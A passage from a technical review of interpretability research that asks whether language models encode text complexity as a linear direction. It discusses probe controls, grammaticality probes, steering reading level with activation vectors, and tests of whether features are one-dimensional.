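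For a more demanding comparison, the researcher fits the same probe to the activations of an untrained model, which has the same architecture but random weights. This model has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the words it receives. In a transformer with small random weights, attention is spread almost evenly over the preceding tokens, so the last activation contains something like an average of random word vectors. With enough training texts, a probe can extract a rough word count from it. Only the improvement over the untrained model's score can be due to what the trained model learned. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses the model before training for this comparison.

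An untrained network can score surprisingly high. When *Shared Is Not Enough* (2026) probed image models for a property of shapes, the untrained network typically scored higher than every trained one. Researchers often leave this control out despite its value. Tsipidi and colleagues say it required too much computation, so they used shuffled reading times instead, which test something different.

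A direction that is very stable across examples may still measure the wrong thing. Armstrong and colleagues computed one vector as the average activation with a correct answer minus the activation with no answer, and a second by subtracting the activation with incorrect answers instead. The first vector was about three to five times as consistent from question to question. In Gemma 2 2B, however, using it to pick answers gave the right one only 27.6% of the time, against 66.5% for the second, because it mostly represented the presence of any answer. A vector computed from long complex texts and short simple ones could be just as consistent but mostly represent length.

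### Leaving out whole topics and collections

A random split puts the same topics and sources in the training and test texts, so a probe that relies on them still scores well. Keeping whole topics or sources out of training makes these shortcuts less useful. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for instance, leaves entire types of scenario out of training so that its probe cannot rely on recurring events. For complexity, one could train the probe on texts about tax and football and test it on texts about kidney disease.

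Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, carried out the most extensive test of this kind on a related property. They used 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages, with labels for the writer's CEFR level. They trained five types of probe on seven text embedding models, which are language models adapted to represent the meaning of whole texts. Their baseline received only essay length, average sentence length and average word length. Agreement with the labels, measured by weighted kappa, was as follows:

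| | Random split | Unseen collection |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Three length features | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Difference | 0.141 | 0.043 |

Most of the probes' advantage disappeared on collections they had not seen. Some fell below the baseline, such as linear regression on the largest Qwen model, which scored 0.248 averaged over all layers. An exception was linear regression on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which scored 0.520 on unseen collections at its best layer, higher than any other probe in the study. Picking the best of many layers and probes makes a high score more likely, but the result still suggests that a simple probe can transfer better than a flexible one.

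The failure doesn't rule out a complexity direction that transfers between topics in English. For five of the nine collections, leaving one out also removed its language from training. The mix of levels changed too, since the Italian essays are almost all at the three lowest levels, while most of the essays in one English collection are at the upper levels. Different teams had assigned the labels, and a probe that ranks essays correctly but places them all a level too high gets a lower weighted kappa. The level of a learner's essay also reflects grammatical mistakes, which a published text at the same reading level wouldn't contain. The study is best read as a warning about random splits, because a score of 0.587 would have seemed good evidence for a general representation of proficiency if Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan hadn't also tested on left-out collections.

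A fairer test for complexity would change one thing at a time. Testing the probe on topics left out of its training data, but within the same collection, keeps the language, raters and scale the same, so a drop in accuracy is easier to attribute to topic. Testing it next on a different collection, and reporting rank correlation alongside the error, would show whether the probe ranks the texts wrongly or only gets the scale wrong.

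### The grammaticality probes

Wang and colleagues' study of grammaticality shows how much more convincing a probe becomes with these precautions. They asked whether models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences by more than how probable the sentences are. Grammaticality differs from probability because an ungrammatical sentence with a common mistake can be more probable than a correct one with an unusual meaning.

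For training data, the researchers took 50,000 sentences from news and books and made damaged copies by inserting words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. They used a language model to rate a sample, and it rated about 94% of the originals and 6% of the damaged copies as acceptable. They then fitted a linear classifier at each layer of six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using a separate fifth of the artificial data to choose the layer and penalty. The chosen layers were mostly near the middle, such as layer 8 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B.

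They then tested the probes on datasets made by linguists, which contain much subtler errors than random deletions. One measure was the chance that a random acceptable sentence scores higher than a random unacceptable one, where guessing gives 0.5. On CoLA, a set of sentences labelled for acceptability, the probes scored about 0.75 to 0.81 and the sentence probabilities 0.64 to 0.69. On SyntaxGym, which tests specific grammatical rules, the probes scored roughly 0.58 to 0.69 and the sentence probabilities 0.52 to 0.54. The probes did clearly better on both datasets, though their accuracy on SyntaxGym was modest.

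Testing on different data also avoids a problem that Bhattacharya and colleagues had found in BLiMP, another of the collections. Its sentences follow templates, so a word-count classifier trained on BLiMP can solve many of its tasks almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues did not train their main probes on BLiMP, so the probes could not learn its templates.

Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on pairs of grammatical sentences in which only one was plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". A good probe should do badly on these pairs, and the probes did much worse than sentence probability, which suggests that they weren't simply detecting anything odd. A probe trained only on English also beat sentence probability on most tests in six other languages. For Swedish in Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored 0.83 and sentence probability scored 0.66.

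Finally, they checked directly whether the probe was just measuring sentence probability. Its scores had rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.47 with sentence probability, and adding probability as an input did not consistently improve its performance. Separate probes could predict the probability from the activations, explaining 51 to 73% of its variance. The activations therefore contained information about both grammaticality and probability, and the grammaticality probe mostly used information other than probability.

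The researchers also found that about ten selected numbers from all the layers together were enough for a reasonable probe. Random selections of the same size also beat guessing, so some of the information about grammaticality is spread widely rather than stored in a few places. Testing an untrained copy of each model would have helped show how much of the result depends on what the models learned.

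A study of complexity could follow the same plan. It would train a probe on matched rewrites by a language model and test it, without refitting, on texts that teachers had simplified and passages that experts had labelled with CEFR levels. It would compare the probe with sentence length, word length, word counts and average surprisal. The researchers could also test the probe on pairs of plainly worded texts about easy and hard subjects, such as a bus timetable and a proof. A probe for linguistic complexity should hardly distinguish the two, while one that has learned to recognise specialist subjects should do so easily.

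A probe would have a high baseline to beat on the teachers' texts, because Vajjala and Lučić's text-only classifier already identifies the reading level of most of them. But the classifier was trained on those articles, so a fair comparison would train it on the same texts as the probe.

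## Changing reading level by adding a vector

The steering claim is that adding αv while a model generates text makes the text more complex. Three studies have tested it: an informal experiment with Wikipedia articles, a paper on summarisation and a paper on a method called Causal-Steer. In all three, adding a vector changed the reading level of the output in at least some models. None shows that models use the same vector to set reading level when they are not steered.

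### Choosing the tokens, layer and strength

To steer a model with h′ = h + αv, the researcher has to choose which tokens to record activations at when computing v, where in the model to add v, and how large to make α. Each choice can determine whether steering works.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varies the tokens from which activations are taken while keeping the intervention fixed. Across three models and four families of tasks, this choice substantially affected how well steering worked. The best vectors came from tokens at which the model was about to produce or continue the desired behavior. Whether the behavior already appeared in the source text did not explain how well the vectors worked. For reading level, activations recorded just after the request "Explain this in academic language" may therefore give a better steering vector than activations recorded on academic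 passages.

The best layer usually lies past the middle of the model. In *Causal-Steer*, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) added a style vector to every possible block of neighbouring layers from 1 to 26 in Qwen2.5 7B. They scored each block by the change in style minus a penalty for repetitive text. Adding the vector at layer 1 alone scored −5.52, and adding it at all 26 layers scored −6.78, so early interventions mostly ruined the output. From layer 5 onwards, single layers scored similarly, from 1.49 to 2.05. The block from layer 18 to layer 23, which they used for their main experiments, scored 3.10. Some of its advantage may come from a larger total change to the activations, because the residual stream is a sum and a vector of length α added at six layers contributes up to 6α.

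A researcher can also add the vector to the output of one part of a layer instead of to the residual stream. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), which studies models that answer questions from retrieved documents, compares these options on 80 examples. Probes usually worked best on the residual stream, but steering worked best on the output of the feed-forward part.

The right strength depends on the model. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, computed a vector that makes explanations use more analogies. In Gemma 2 models, its effect peaked at α = 1 and the output collapsed at 1.5, while Qwen 2.5 models were still improving at 2. Xu traced collapses at high strength to the word "Imagine", which contributed about 10% of the vector's length, and prevented them by removing that word's contribution. Much of a complexity vector's effect could also come from a few words such as "furthermore".

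### An informal experiment with Wikipedia articles

A hobbyist working with an AI assistant described the simplest of the three studies in a blog post. The hobbyist computed the vector as a difference in means from 23 pairs of articles, each made up of an ordinary English Wikipedia article and the Simple English Wikipedia article on the same subject, such as DNA, gravity or the Renaissance. The ordinary articles had an average Flesch–Kincaid grade of 13.0, and the simple ones 8.7. The hobbyist then added the vector at strengths α from −5 to 5, in steps of 0.25, while Qwen 3 4B answered the prompt "Can you explain quantum mechanics please?" For α between −4 and 4, a straight line explained 89.6% of the variance in the answers' grades.

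Two published settings are enough to recover this line. The hobbyist used it to choose α = −4.609 for a target of grade 6 and α = 2.422 for grade 15. The slope is therefore 9 / (2.422 + 4.609), or about 1.28 grades per unit of α, and the line is

grade ≈ 11.9 + 1.28α

so the unsteered model writes at about grade 12. At the two settings, the model's answers to a different prompt, about the sun, had grades of 6.6 and 15.2.

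The setting for grade 6, α = −4.609, is outside the range that the hobbyist calls well behaved. At the lower edge of that range, α = −4, the line gives grade 6.8. The answer at −4.609 is mostly readable, but near the end it includes the phrase "things like things we eat because plants grow because they get sunlight".

The average sentence had 13.3 words in the simple answer and 22.9 in the complex one. Given these lengths, the grades imply averages of about 1.44 and 1.85 syllables per word. Longer sentences account for 3.7 of the 8.6 grades between the two answers, and longer words account for the other 4.9. Steering also changed the content, even though the articles in each pair shared a subject. Only the complex answer lists the layers of the sun and mentions solar flares, and only the simple one gives the sun's age.

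The high R² is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from one prompt. The model produced one text for each value of α and always chose the most probable next token, so neighbouring values can give almost the same answer, and the roughly 33 answers between −4 and 4 are not independent tests. The hobbyist also did not try random vectors of the same length, so we don't know how often an arbitrary vector would produce a similar line.

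An earlier attempt in the same post suggests that this could happen easily. The hobbyist had first looked for a "tedium" vector by contrasting 20 texts that repeated one sentence for thousands of tokens with 20 random extracts from the Pile. Adding this vector also changed the grade of the output, and a straight line explained 72% of the variance. The hobbyist concluded that the tedium vector happened to point in roughly the same direction as a complexity vector. But the result also means that a vector can change the Flesch–Kincaid grade nearly linearly even if it wasn't derived from texts chosen for their reading level.

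The layer matters for interpreting the result, too. The post describes adding the tedium vector at the last of the model's 36 layers, and the Wikipedia experiment apparently kept this method. At the last layer, the probability of a next word y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), as in the theory of Park and colleagues. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, adding αv multiplies the weight of every word by

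exp(αv · γ(y))

This factor is the same whether the text is about the sun or tax, so the vector acts as a fixed list of bonuses and penalties for tokens. It can favour long words, and lengthen sentences by making full stops less likely. If the hobbyist did steer at the last layer, the experiment shows which tokens are typical of the ordinary Wikipedia, but provides little evidence about whether the middle layers represent complexity.

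The hobbyist repeated the experiment on seven other small models. In Gemma 3 4B, the line explained 84.9% of the variance and had a slope of 0.93 grades per unit. In Llama 3.2 3B, it explained only 9.3%, which is compatible with no effect (p = 0.138). The grade rose with α within two separate ranges, with a sudden break between them. A small change in α may have altered an early word of the answer and therefore the rest of it, which can easily happen with a single prompt. This explanation is simpler than the hobbyist's suspicion that the model is intrinsically different. Braun and colleagues tested the same Llama model, averaging over many articles, and report that readability steering worked at every model size.

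### Steering the readability of summaries

The study by Braun and colleagues is much larger, covering thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The texts in each pair are also more closely matched in content. Claude 3 Sonnet generated short articles on 20 subjects, from sport to philosophy, and summarised each one twice, once in plain words and short sentences and once in advanced vocabulary and complex sentences. Because the same model wrote both summaries, the vector does not contrast machine writing with human writing. The researchers computed a difference-in-means vector at the last token from 100 such pairs, then added it at middle to late layers while the models summarised real news articles, chat conversations and scientific papers.

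They compared steering with a plain request for "simple and easy to understand language" or for "complex and sophisticated language". The table shows the results for news summaries written by Llama 3.2 1B. One trained scorer predicts a US school grade, and the other gives higher scores to simpler text.

| Condition | Predicted grade | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| Steered towards complex, strength 2 | 14.29 | −0.92 |
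| Steered towards complex, strength 1 | 13.72 | −0.68 |
| Asked for complex language | 15.15 | −0.77 |
| No steering, neutral prompt | 12.58 | −0.59 |
| Asked for simple language | 10.35 | −0.36 |
| Steered towards simple, strength 1 | 10.24 | −0.36 |
| Steered towards simple, strength 2 | 11.10 | −0.30 |

Steering at strength 1 lowered the predicted grade by 2.3, about as much as asking for simpler text did. Asking for more complex text raised the grade by 2.6, while steering raised it by only 1.1, or 1.7 at double strength. At double strength towards simple text, the predicted grade went back up even though the simplicity score kept rising, and the spread of the grades nearly doubled. Braun and colleagues also report an average of the two scores, but it is hard to interpret because the scales run in opposite directions.

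GPT-5-mini rated summaries at each strength from 0 to 1 for simplicity, fluency and faithfulness to the article:

| Strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 towards complex | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 2 towards complex | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| 1 towards complex | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 towards complex | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 towards simple | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
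| 1 towards simple | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 2 towards simple | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 towards simple | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Up to a strength of 1, the vector changed simplicity a great deal and did little damage to the text. At a strength of 2, fluency fell by more than half. The effect on simplicity was also far from linear. The judge already rated the unsteered summaries as simple, so the vector could make them much more complex but only slightly simpler.

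People also counted contradictions between summaries and articles. Among 25 summaries by Llama 3.2 1B, they found 4 contradictions without steering, 7 with steering towards complex text at strength 1.5, and 5 with steering towards simple text. These differences are small enough to be chance. Steering with a sentiment vector led to more contradictions (10 and 9), probably because a cheerful summary of bad news has to change the facts.

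Steering and prompting together had the largest effect. When a model was asked for complex language and steered toward it at strength 1, it wrote that Prince Harry's new posting would bring a "revitalization of his erstwhile aviator's inclinations". When it was asked for simple language and steered with the opposite vector, it wrote that he used to fly helicopters in Afghanistan "and liked flying". Even at this moderate strength, steering and prompting could change the message. In a neutral summary by Llama 3.2 3B, the head of the World Bank warned that the United States would cause an economic disaster unless it raised its debt limit. The complex version began with the claim that the country "is precipitating a global economic calamity".

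Braun and colleagues also tried not adding the vector at tokens whose activations were already past the average for the target style. This reduced the damage to the text but also weakened the effect on readability. Once the opening is complex, adding the same vector at every later token may push the activations further than necessary.

### Causal-Steer

Wang, Yao and Chen wanted to obtain a style vector without content-matched pairs, which are expensive to make. Their method contrasts two versions of a model instead of two groups of texts. They first train a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, to write in one style while the original weights stay fixed. A second adapter learns the opposite style. The training includes a term that pulls the activations of texts in the same style together and pushes those of the other style away. For each input dᵢ, they then compute

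xᵢ = f(model with adapter, dᵢ) − f(model without adapter, dᵢ)

where f is the output of a layer's feed-forward part, averaged over the generated tokens. The input is identical on both sides, so its content should cancel. But an adapter trained on simple answers may also choose simpler facts. If each version of the model writes its own answer, as the definition suggests, only the question is the same, and the difference can still include the content of the answers.

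They reverse the sign of the differences from the simple adapter so that all the differences point from simple to complex. To remove noise, they project the differences onto their top eight principal components. They then combine them with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, because unusual examples affect it less than an average. Finally, they scale the resulting vector to length one, multiply it by α, and add it at layers 18 to 23.

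The paper justifies the denoising step by describing each difference as one shared style vector plus unrelated content. This reasoning does not support the step, because principal components capture variation and a vector that is identical in every example does not vary. The step can find the style vector only if the vector's size differs between examples, which is plausible because the adapter will change some answers more than others. The step did help in practice, as the accuracy of Qwen's simple answers fell from 6.85 to 5.20 out of 10 without it.

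For the main test, the models answered 100 questions from ELI5, a collection of questions and plain-language explanations from Reddit. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including scientific accuracy and how difficult the knowledge in them was. Each table cell gives the score when steering towards complex answers, then the score when steering towards simple ones.

| Model and method | Difficulty | Accuracy | Flesch–Kincaid | SMOG | Coleman–Liau |
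|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: difference in means, last token | 5.37 / 4.18 | 8.19 / 7.58 | 16.28 / 13.64 | 15.57 / 11.19 | 15.64 / 15.71 |
| Qwen: attention heads, last token | 5.16 / 4.17 | 8.48 / 7.83 | 16.64 / 13.78 | 15.05 / 17.48 | 15.45 / 17.14 |
| Qwen: difference in means, all tokens | 8.00 / 2.85 | 7.91 / 6.59 | 19.98 / 11.97 | 19.24 / 12.07 | 29.08 / 10.81 |
| Qwen: mixing fine-tuned weights | 8.36 / 3.47 | 7.60 / 7.64 | 20.67 / 11.38 | 22.49 / 11.37 | 26.91 / 10.02 |
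| Qwen: Causal-Steer | 8.42 / 2.77 | 8.59 / 6.85 | 22.78 / 10.71 | 21.97 / 9.05 | 31.55 / 7.46 |
| Llama: difference in means, all tokens | 6.62 / 1.97 | 5.53 / 4.01 | 20.04 / 12.69 | 19.68 / 10.80 | 21.60 / 9.98 |
| Llama: mixing fine-tuned weights | 6.63 / 2.96 | 8.15 / 7.26 | 19.00 / 9.54 | 20.05 / 10.69 | 26.86 / 8.67 |
| Llama: Causal-Steer | 7.22 / 1.92 | 7.44 / 4.06 | 20.54 / 6.16 | 22.54 / 8.02 | 29.52 / 6.97 |

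Causal-Steer produced the widest range of difficulty in both models, but most of the improvement over the weakest methods comes from averaging over all tokens instead of using only the last one. With averaging, a plain difference in means produced answers in Qwen rated 8.00 for difficulty when steered towards complex and 2.85 when steered towards simple, close to Causal-Steer's 8.42 and 2.77. When Wang, Yao and Chen removed the comparison with and without an adapter from their own method, the ratings were still 7.90 and 2.85. When they used only the last token, answers steered towards complex were rated less difficult (4.26) than those steered towards simple (4.73).

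The published scores do not include unsteered answers, but one baseline that had almost no effect in Qwen gives a rough idea of how they would score. Its difficulty was near 4.9 and its accuracy near 8.5 in both directions. If the unsteered model scores similarly, Causal-Steer raised difficulty by about 3.5 points without reducing accuracy, but when it lowered difficulty by about 2 points, it also reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

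Simplifying lowered answer quality far more in Llama, where Causal-Steer's answers scored 4.06 for accuracy, 6.88 for relevance and 6.58 for fluency. Mixing fine-tuned weights kept accuracy at 7.26 but left the answers harder to read. Since stronger steering generally changes the style more and lowers quality more, a fair comparison would adjust each method until the answers were equally difficult and then compare their accuracy.

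Readability formulas sometimes give opposite results about whether a text became simpler. With the method that shifts selected attention heads in Qwen, answers steered towards simple had a Flesch–Kincaid grade 2.9 lower than those steered towards complex, but a SMOG grade 2.4 higher and a Coleman–Liau grade 1.7 higher. GPT-4.1 rated Llama's simple answers almost equally difficult under Causal-Steer (1.92) and the plain difference in means (1.97), although their Flesch–Kincaid grades were 6.16 and 12.69. Two studies that each reported a different one of these measures could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which method works.

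The answers with the most extreme grades also seem unnatural. A Coleman–Liau grade of 31.55 requires an average of at least (31.55 + 15.8) / 5.88 ≈ 8.1 letters per word, far more than in ordinary academic prose. Either the answers consisted almost entirely of long technical terms, or the program counted formulas and joined words as single words.

Three people also ranked three methods' answers to 50 questions. They ranked Causal-Steer's answer first in 65% of complex cases and 59% of simple ones, and they ranked the plain difference in means first in 23% and 26%. They judged style and quality together, so their rankings do not measure reading level separately.

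Perhaps the most interesting result for a complexity direction is that training on simple answers alone produced a vector that could also make answers more complex. Wang, Yao and Chen trained an adapter on simple answers, without the contrastive term, and computed the vector from it. Adding this vector to Qwen's activations gave a difficulty of 2.80, and subtracting it gave 8.40.

Steering here still largely changes conceptual complexity. When asked whether electric and magnetic fields affect space and time, Qwen compared curved spacetime to a trampoline when steered toward simple text, and discussed vacuum polarisation and quantum gravity when steered toward complex text. Because these answers convey different ideas, the experiment is evidence that a vector can change how much specialist knowledge an answer contains, but only weak evidence for a complexity direction distinct from content.

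### Steering compared with asking

Users usually change a chatbot's reading level by asking for a different one. In the hobbyist's test of Qwen 3 4B, naming a grade lowered the reading level but did not control it. The unsteered model writes at about grade 12 when the prompt does not mention grades. With the request "Please explain quantum mechanics at an nth grade reading level", its answers stayed at about grades 6 to 9, whichever grade the prompt named. The words "grade reading level" probably suggest writing for schoolchildren even when the number is 16. When Braun and colleagues asked for sophisticated language instead, even a model with one billion parameters wrote more complex summaries.

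They also found that asking the model works better in larger models. Steering had an advantage mainly in small models, and in larger ones the two methods were about equal. Asking hardly affected the quality of the summaries at any size. In Xu's experiments with analogies, asking worked better than steering in all seven chat models. In Gemma 2 9B, ratings rose from 3.22 out of 5 to 3.94 with steering and to 4.54 with asking. Wang, Yao and Chen report no scores for asking on their complexity task.

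A program can also control a text's grade level without a vector. Bialik and Cummings, in *Toward Grade-Aligned Educational Text Generation with Training-Free Readability Steering*, calculate the Flesch–Kincaid grade of the text so far and adjust the scores of possible next tokens to bring the grade closer to a target. This requires no information about how the model represents complexity, so generating text at the intended grade is not by itself evidence of a complexity direction.

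### What successful steering proves

Steering shows that adding a vector is enough to change the output under the conditions tested. This doesn't establish how the model simplifies a text on request, because the vector may push activations in a way that never occurs without steering.

Successful steering does not identify a unique direction either. Suppose g is the gradient of the output's complexity with respect to the activation, so that it points in the direction in which a small push has the largest effect. For small α, the change in complexity is approximately

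αg · v

In the earlier example with three numbers, let g = (1, 1, 0). The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 5) then both have an effect of 3α, although they are 77 degrees apart. Any vector with a positive dot product with g raises complexity to some extent, including a vector for formality or for the expertise of the intended reader.

Experiments on other behaviors show the same ambiguity. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) used seven types of prompt to compute vectors for 36 behaviors of Llama 2 7B. Vectors computed from different prompt types for the same behavior pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual pairs agreed more closely, and when the two groups of activations were better separated along the vector. Researchers can measure both for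 content-matched texts before generating anything. If the shifts from simple to complex versions disagree as much as the sentiment shifts Du and colleagues measured, a complexity vector may work on average but fail on many individual texts.

### Random vectors and better controls

Adding any vector to a model's activations can disturb the model, which may then write shorter or stranger sentences. Researchers therefore compare their vector with random vectors of the same length. In Xu's experiment, random vectors left the rating at 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94, so a general disturbance does not explain the increase. None of the three studies of reading level reports this comparison.

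A random vector is a weak control, however. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, the size used by Qwen 3 4B, its cosine with any given direction typically has a magnitude of about 0.02. Most random vectors therefore barely affect complexity, but they also don't resemble vectors for length, formality or topic. Braun and colleagues provide a partial check against vectors for other attributes. Their topic and sentiment vectors hardly changed readability at moderate strengths.

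Xu tested more directly whether the analogy vector merely made the text simpler. Adding the vector lengthened answers to creative writing prompts from 49 to 57 tokens and kept them fluent, which does not look like simplification. Subtracting it on prompts that naturally invite analogies lowered the rating for analogy quality from 3.22 to 2.41. For complexity, the reverse check would test whether the complexity vector still raises reading level when the prompt fixes the answer's length, tone and facts.

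A stricter control uses the same texts as the complexity vector. The researcher randomly labels one version in each pair as complex, computes the difference in means and scales it to the length of the real vector. Repeating this a hundred times gives vectors built from the same topics and genres but with, on average, no consistent difference in complexity. If the real vector changes the grade more than nearly all of them across many prompts, its effect must depend on which text in each pair is labeled complex. Flaws that recur in every pair would still need separate checks.

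### Readable variables that do not control the output

The layer where a probe works best can be a poor place to steer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, probes worked best at the last layer. Adding a joy vector there raised the predicted probability of joy in the model's text by 0.021, compared with 0.019 for a random vector. Adding the joy vector at layer 18 raised it by 0.152, and adding it at four layers together raised it by 0.549.

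Wang, Dang and colleagues emphasise the 26-fold difference in effect between adding the vector at four layers and adding it only at the last layer, but this compares four additions with one. The ratio between the two single layers is about seven, and with 30 prompts the interval for the effect at layer 18 just includes zero. Across the three models, the best layer for steering was between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, while the best layer for probes ranged from 29% to 100%. In one model, the best steering layer came after the best probe layer. Researchers should therefore choose the steering layer by testing its effect on generated text.

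Steering can fail even at a layer where a property is easy to detect in the activations. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes final gains and losses from those that exist only on paper. People tend to take different risks in the two cases. A difference-in-means vector from 756 pairs of prompts separated the two cases in new prompts. Walsh and Barkett then steered with the vector while the model chose bets of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs in 648 scenarios. The median change in the bet was zero at every strength, and the average bet rose slightly whether they added or subtracted the vector.

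The vector also had little effect when they asked the model directly which kind of situation it was reading, raising the share of "realized" answers only from 14% to 20%. Their result could therefore mean that the model represents the distinction but does not use it for betting, or that adding the vector is a poor way to change the representation. A failed attempt to steer reading level would be ambiguous in the same way.

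Xu's work shows that training can determine whether a difference that can be read from a model's activations affects its output. Base models, which have not had chat training, already had different activations for requests for literal and analogical explanations. Adding that difference to the activations had almost no effect on the text in Gemma 2 base models, but it had some effect in Qwen 2.5 base models, whose training data include many instructions. The cosine similarity between the vectors before and after chat training was 0.94 to 0.97 in Qwen but only 0.37 to 0.66 in Gemma. All published steering results for reading level come from models that can follow instructions, so they do not show whether a complexity vector would work in a base model.

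To test whether a model actually uses a complexity direction u, a researcher could ask the same question twice, once with a request for simple language and once with a request for academic language. If the model uses the direction, the academic request should give a higher projection onto u. The researcher can then give the academic run the projection p from the simple run and leave everything at right angles to u unchanged:

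h′ = h + (p − h · u)u

If the answer becomes simpler even though the prompt still asks for academic language, the model was relying on the activation's position along u. This change also keeps projections within the range the model produces without steering, unlike the strong steering that made the summaries and the simple answers incoherent.

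## Testing whether complexity is one direction or several

A vector that raises the grade of a model's answers usually changes several things at once. In the Wikipedia experiment, the complex answer about the sun had longer sentences, longer words and different facts from the simple one. The model may represent these as one property or as several.

### Three possible arrangements

Suppose a writer takes a simple text and makes three new versions: one with longer sentences, one with rarer words, and one with more ideas in the same number of words. Call the resulting changes in the activation s, r and d. There are at least three ways in which they could be related:

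- A shared direction: s, r and d are all positive multiples of one vector.
- Separate directions: s, r and d point different ways, but long sentences, rare words and dense ideas tend to occur in the same texts.
- An inseparable subspace: complexity occupies a plane or something larger, and no choice of axes splits it into independent parts.

It is hard to tell from ordinary texts whether a model represents complexity along one shared direction or several separate ones. Suppose sentence length, word rarity and idea density have separate directions s, r and d, which are at right angles and have length 1. The difference in mean activations between texts that differ in all three features is then v = s + r + d, which has a cosine of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each direction. A probe along v ranks ordinary texts well by complexity, and adding v to the activations makes sentences longer, words rarer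 and ideas denser. A single shared direction would produce the same results.

The steering studies contain one weak hint that complexity has separate directions. Shifting attention heads in Qwen lowered the Flesch–Kincaid grade but raised the SMOG grade. The principal components in *AdaptiveK* are not evidence for one direction or for several.

### Features that cannot be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature really needs more than one dimension. Take a feature whose values are points in a plane. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes gives coordinates a and b that meet either of two conditions. One is independence:

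p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

Latitude and longitude are roughly like this. The other condition is that the points form a mixture, meaning they fall into two groups that don't overlap, and b is zero throughout one group. Dog breed is an example, since a poodle has no value for "beagle". A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation is irreducible.

The days of the week are irreducible in this sense because they lie on a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. However the axes are rotated, knowing a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, so the coordinates are never independent. The circle also fails the mixture condition, because a straight line can pass through at most two of its points.

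Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

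They searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation h as a much longer list of numbers f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuild h from that list:

f = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

Here σ is a function that sets most entries to zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises non-zero entries. Two columns could span the plane of the weekdays, but most days would then need both. The penalty is lower if many columns are spread around the circle and each day uses one. A plane therefore shows up as a cluster of features with similar directions. Finding several features for a property does not show that the property has several independent parts.

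Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, the circles for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility. Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. When they moved the activation in its early layers to another day's place on the circle and set everything else to its average, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 got only 8 of the 49 right despite having the circles, so finding a circle in a model's activations does not show that the model can use it for the task.

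The criterion can split complexity into parts other than vocabulary and sentence structure. Suppose that one direction carries a vocabulary score and a perpendicular direction carries a sentence-structure score. The scores are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new scores, one for overall complexity with variance 1.6 and one for the balance between vocabulary and structure with variance 0.4. The new scores are uncorrelated and, because the distribution is normal, independent, so the plane is reducible. Overall complexity has 80% of the variance, so ordinary texts would look almost one-dimensional even though the model has two directions.

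The answer also depends on which texts a researcher uses. If children's stories score low on both measures and the two scores vary independently in all other texts, the plane may count as irreducible even though the model can change either score alone. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical and do not involve interventions.

Complexity would be irreducible to a single direction if the activations for texts of steadily rising level lay along an arc. The vectors from simple to intermediate text and from intermediate to complex text would then point in different directions, and the line between the means of the two extremes would not pass through the intermediate texts.

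*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) describes a way to look for subspaces without labels. The method rotates the activation space and divides it into parts so that every activation has a close neighbour within each part, which makes the parts as independent as possible. If two parts still share a lot of information, the method merges them. Huang and Hahn tested it on five cases in GPT-2 small where researchers already knew what information the model was passing on. The effect of swapping that information was concentrated in a few parts. On a scale where 0 means the effect is spread evenly, the average score was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation. To study complexity, one could change only the words of a text, then only its sentence lengths, and see whether the same parts of the activation change.

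### How the parts of complexity go together in texts

A model trained on text would be most likely to represent two properties as one direction if they nearly always occur together. Linguists have measured how often the properties of complex text do so.

The program Coh-Metrix computes dozens of measures of a text's words, grammar and cohesion. In *Coh-metrix* (2011), Graesser, McNamara and Kulikowich discuss five factors that account for most of the variance between texts of different grades and types: word concreteness, syntactic simplicity, referential cohesion (how much sentences refer to the same things), causal cohesion and narrativity. Vocabulary and sentence structure are therefore separate factors. But the factors also capture differences other than reading difficulty. Narrativity, for example, is close to genre.

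The share of variance that a single component explains shows how closely measures go together. If p measures all have the same correlation c with one another, the first principal component explains

(1 + (p − 1)c) / p

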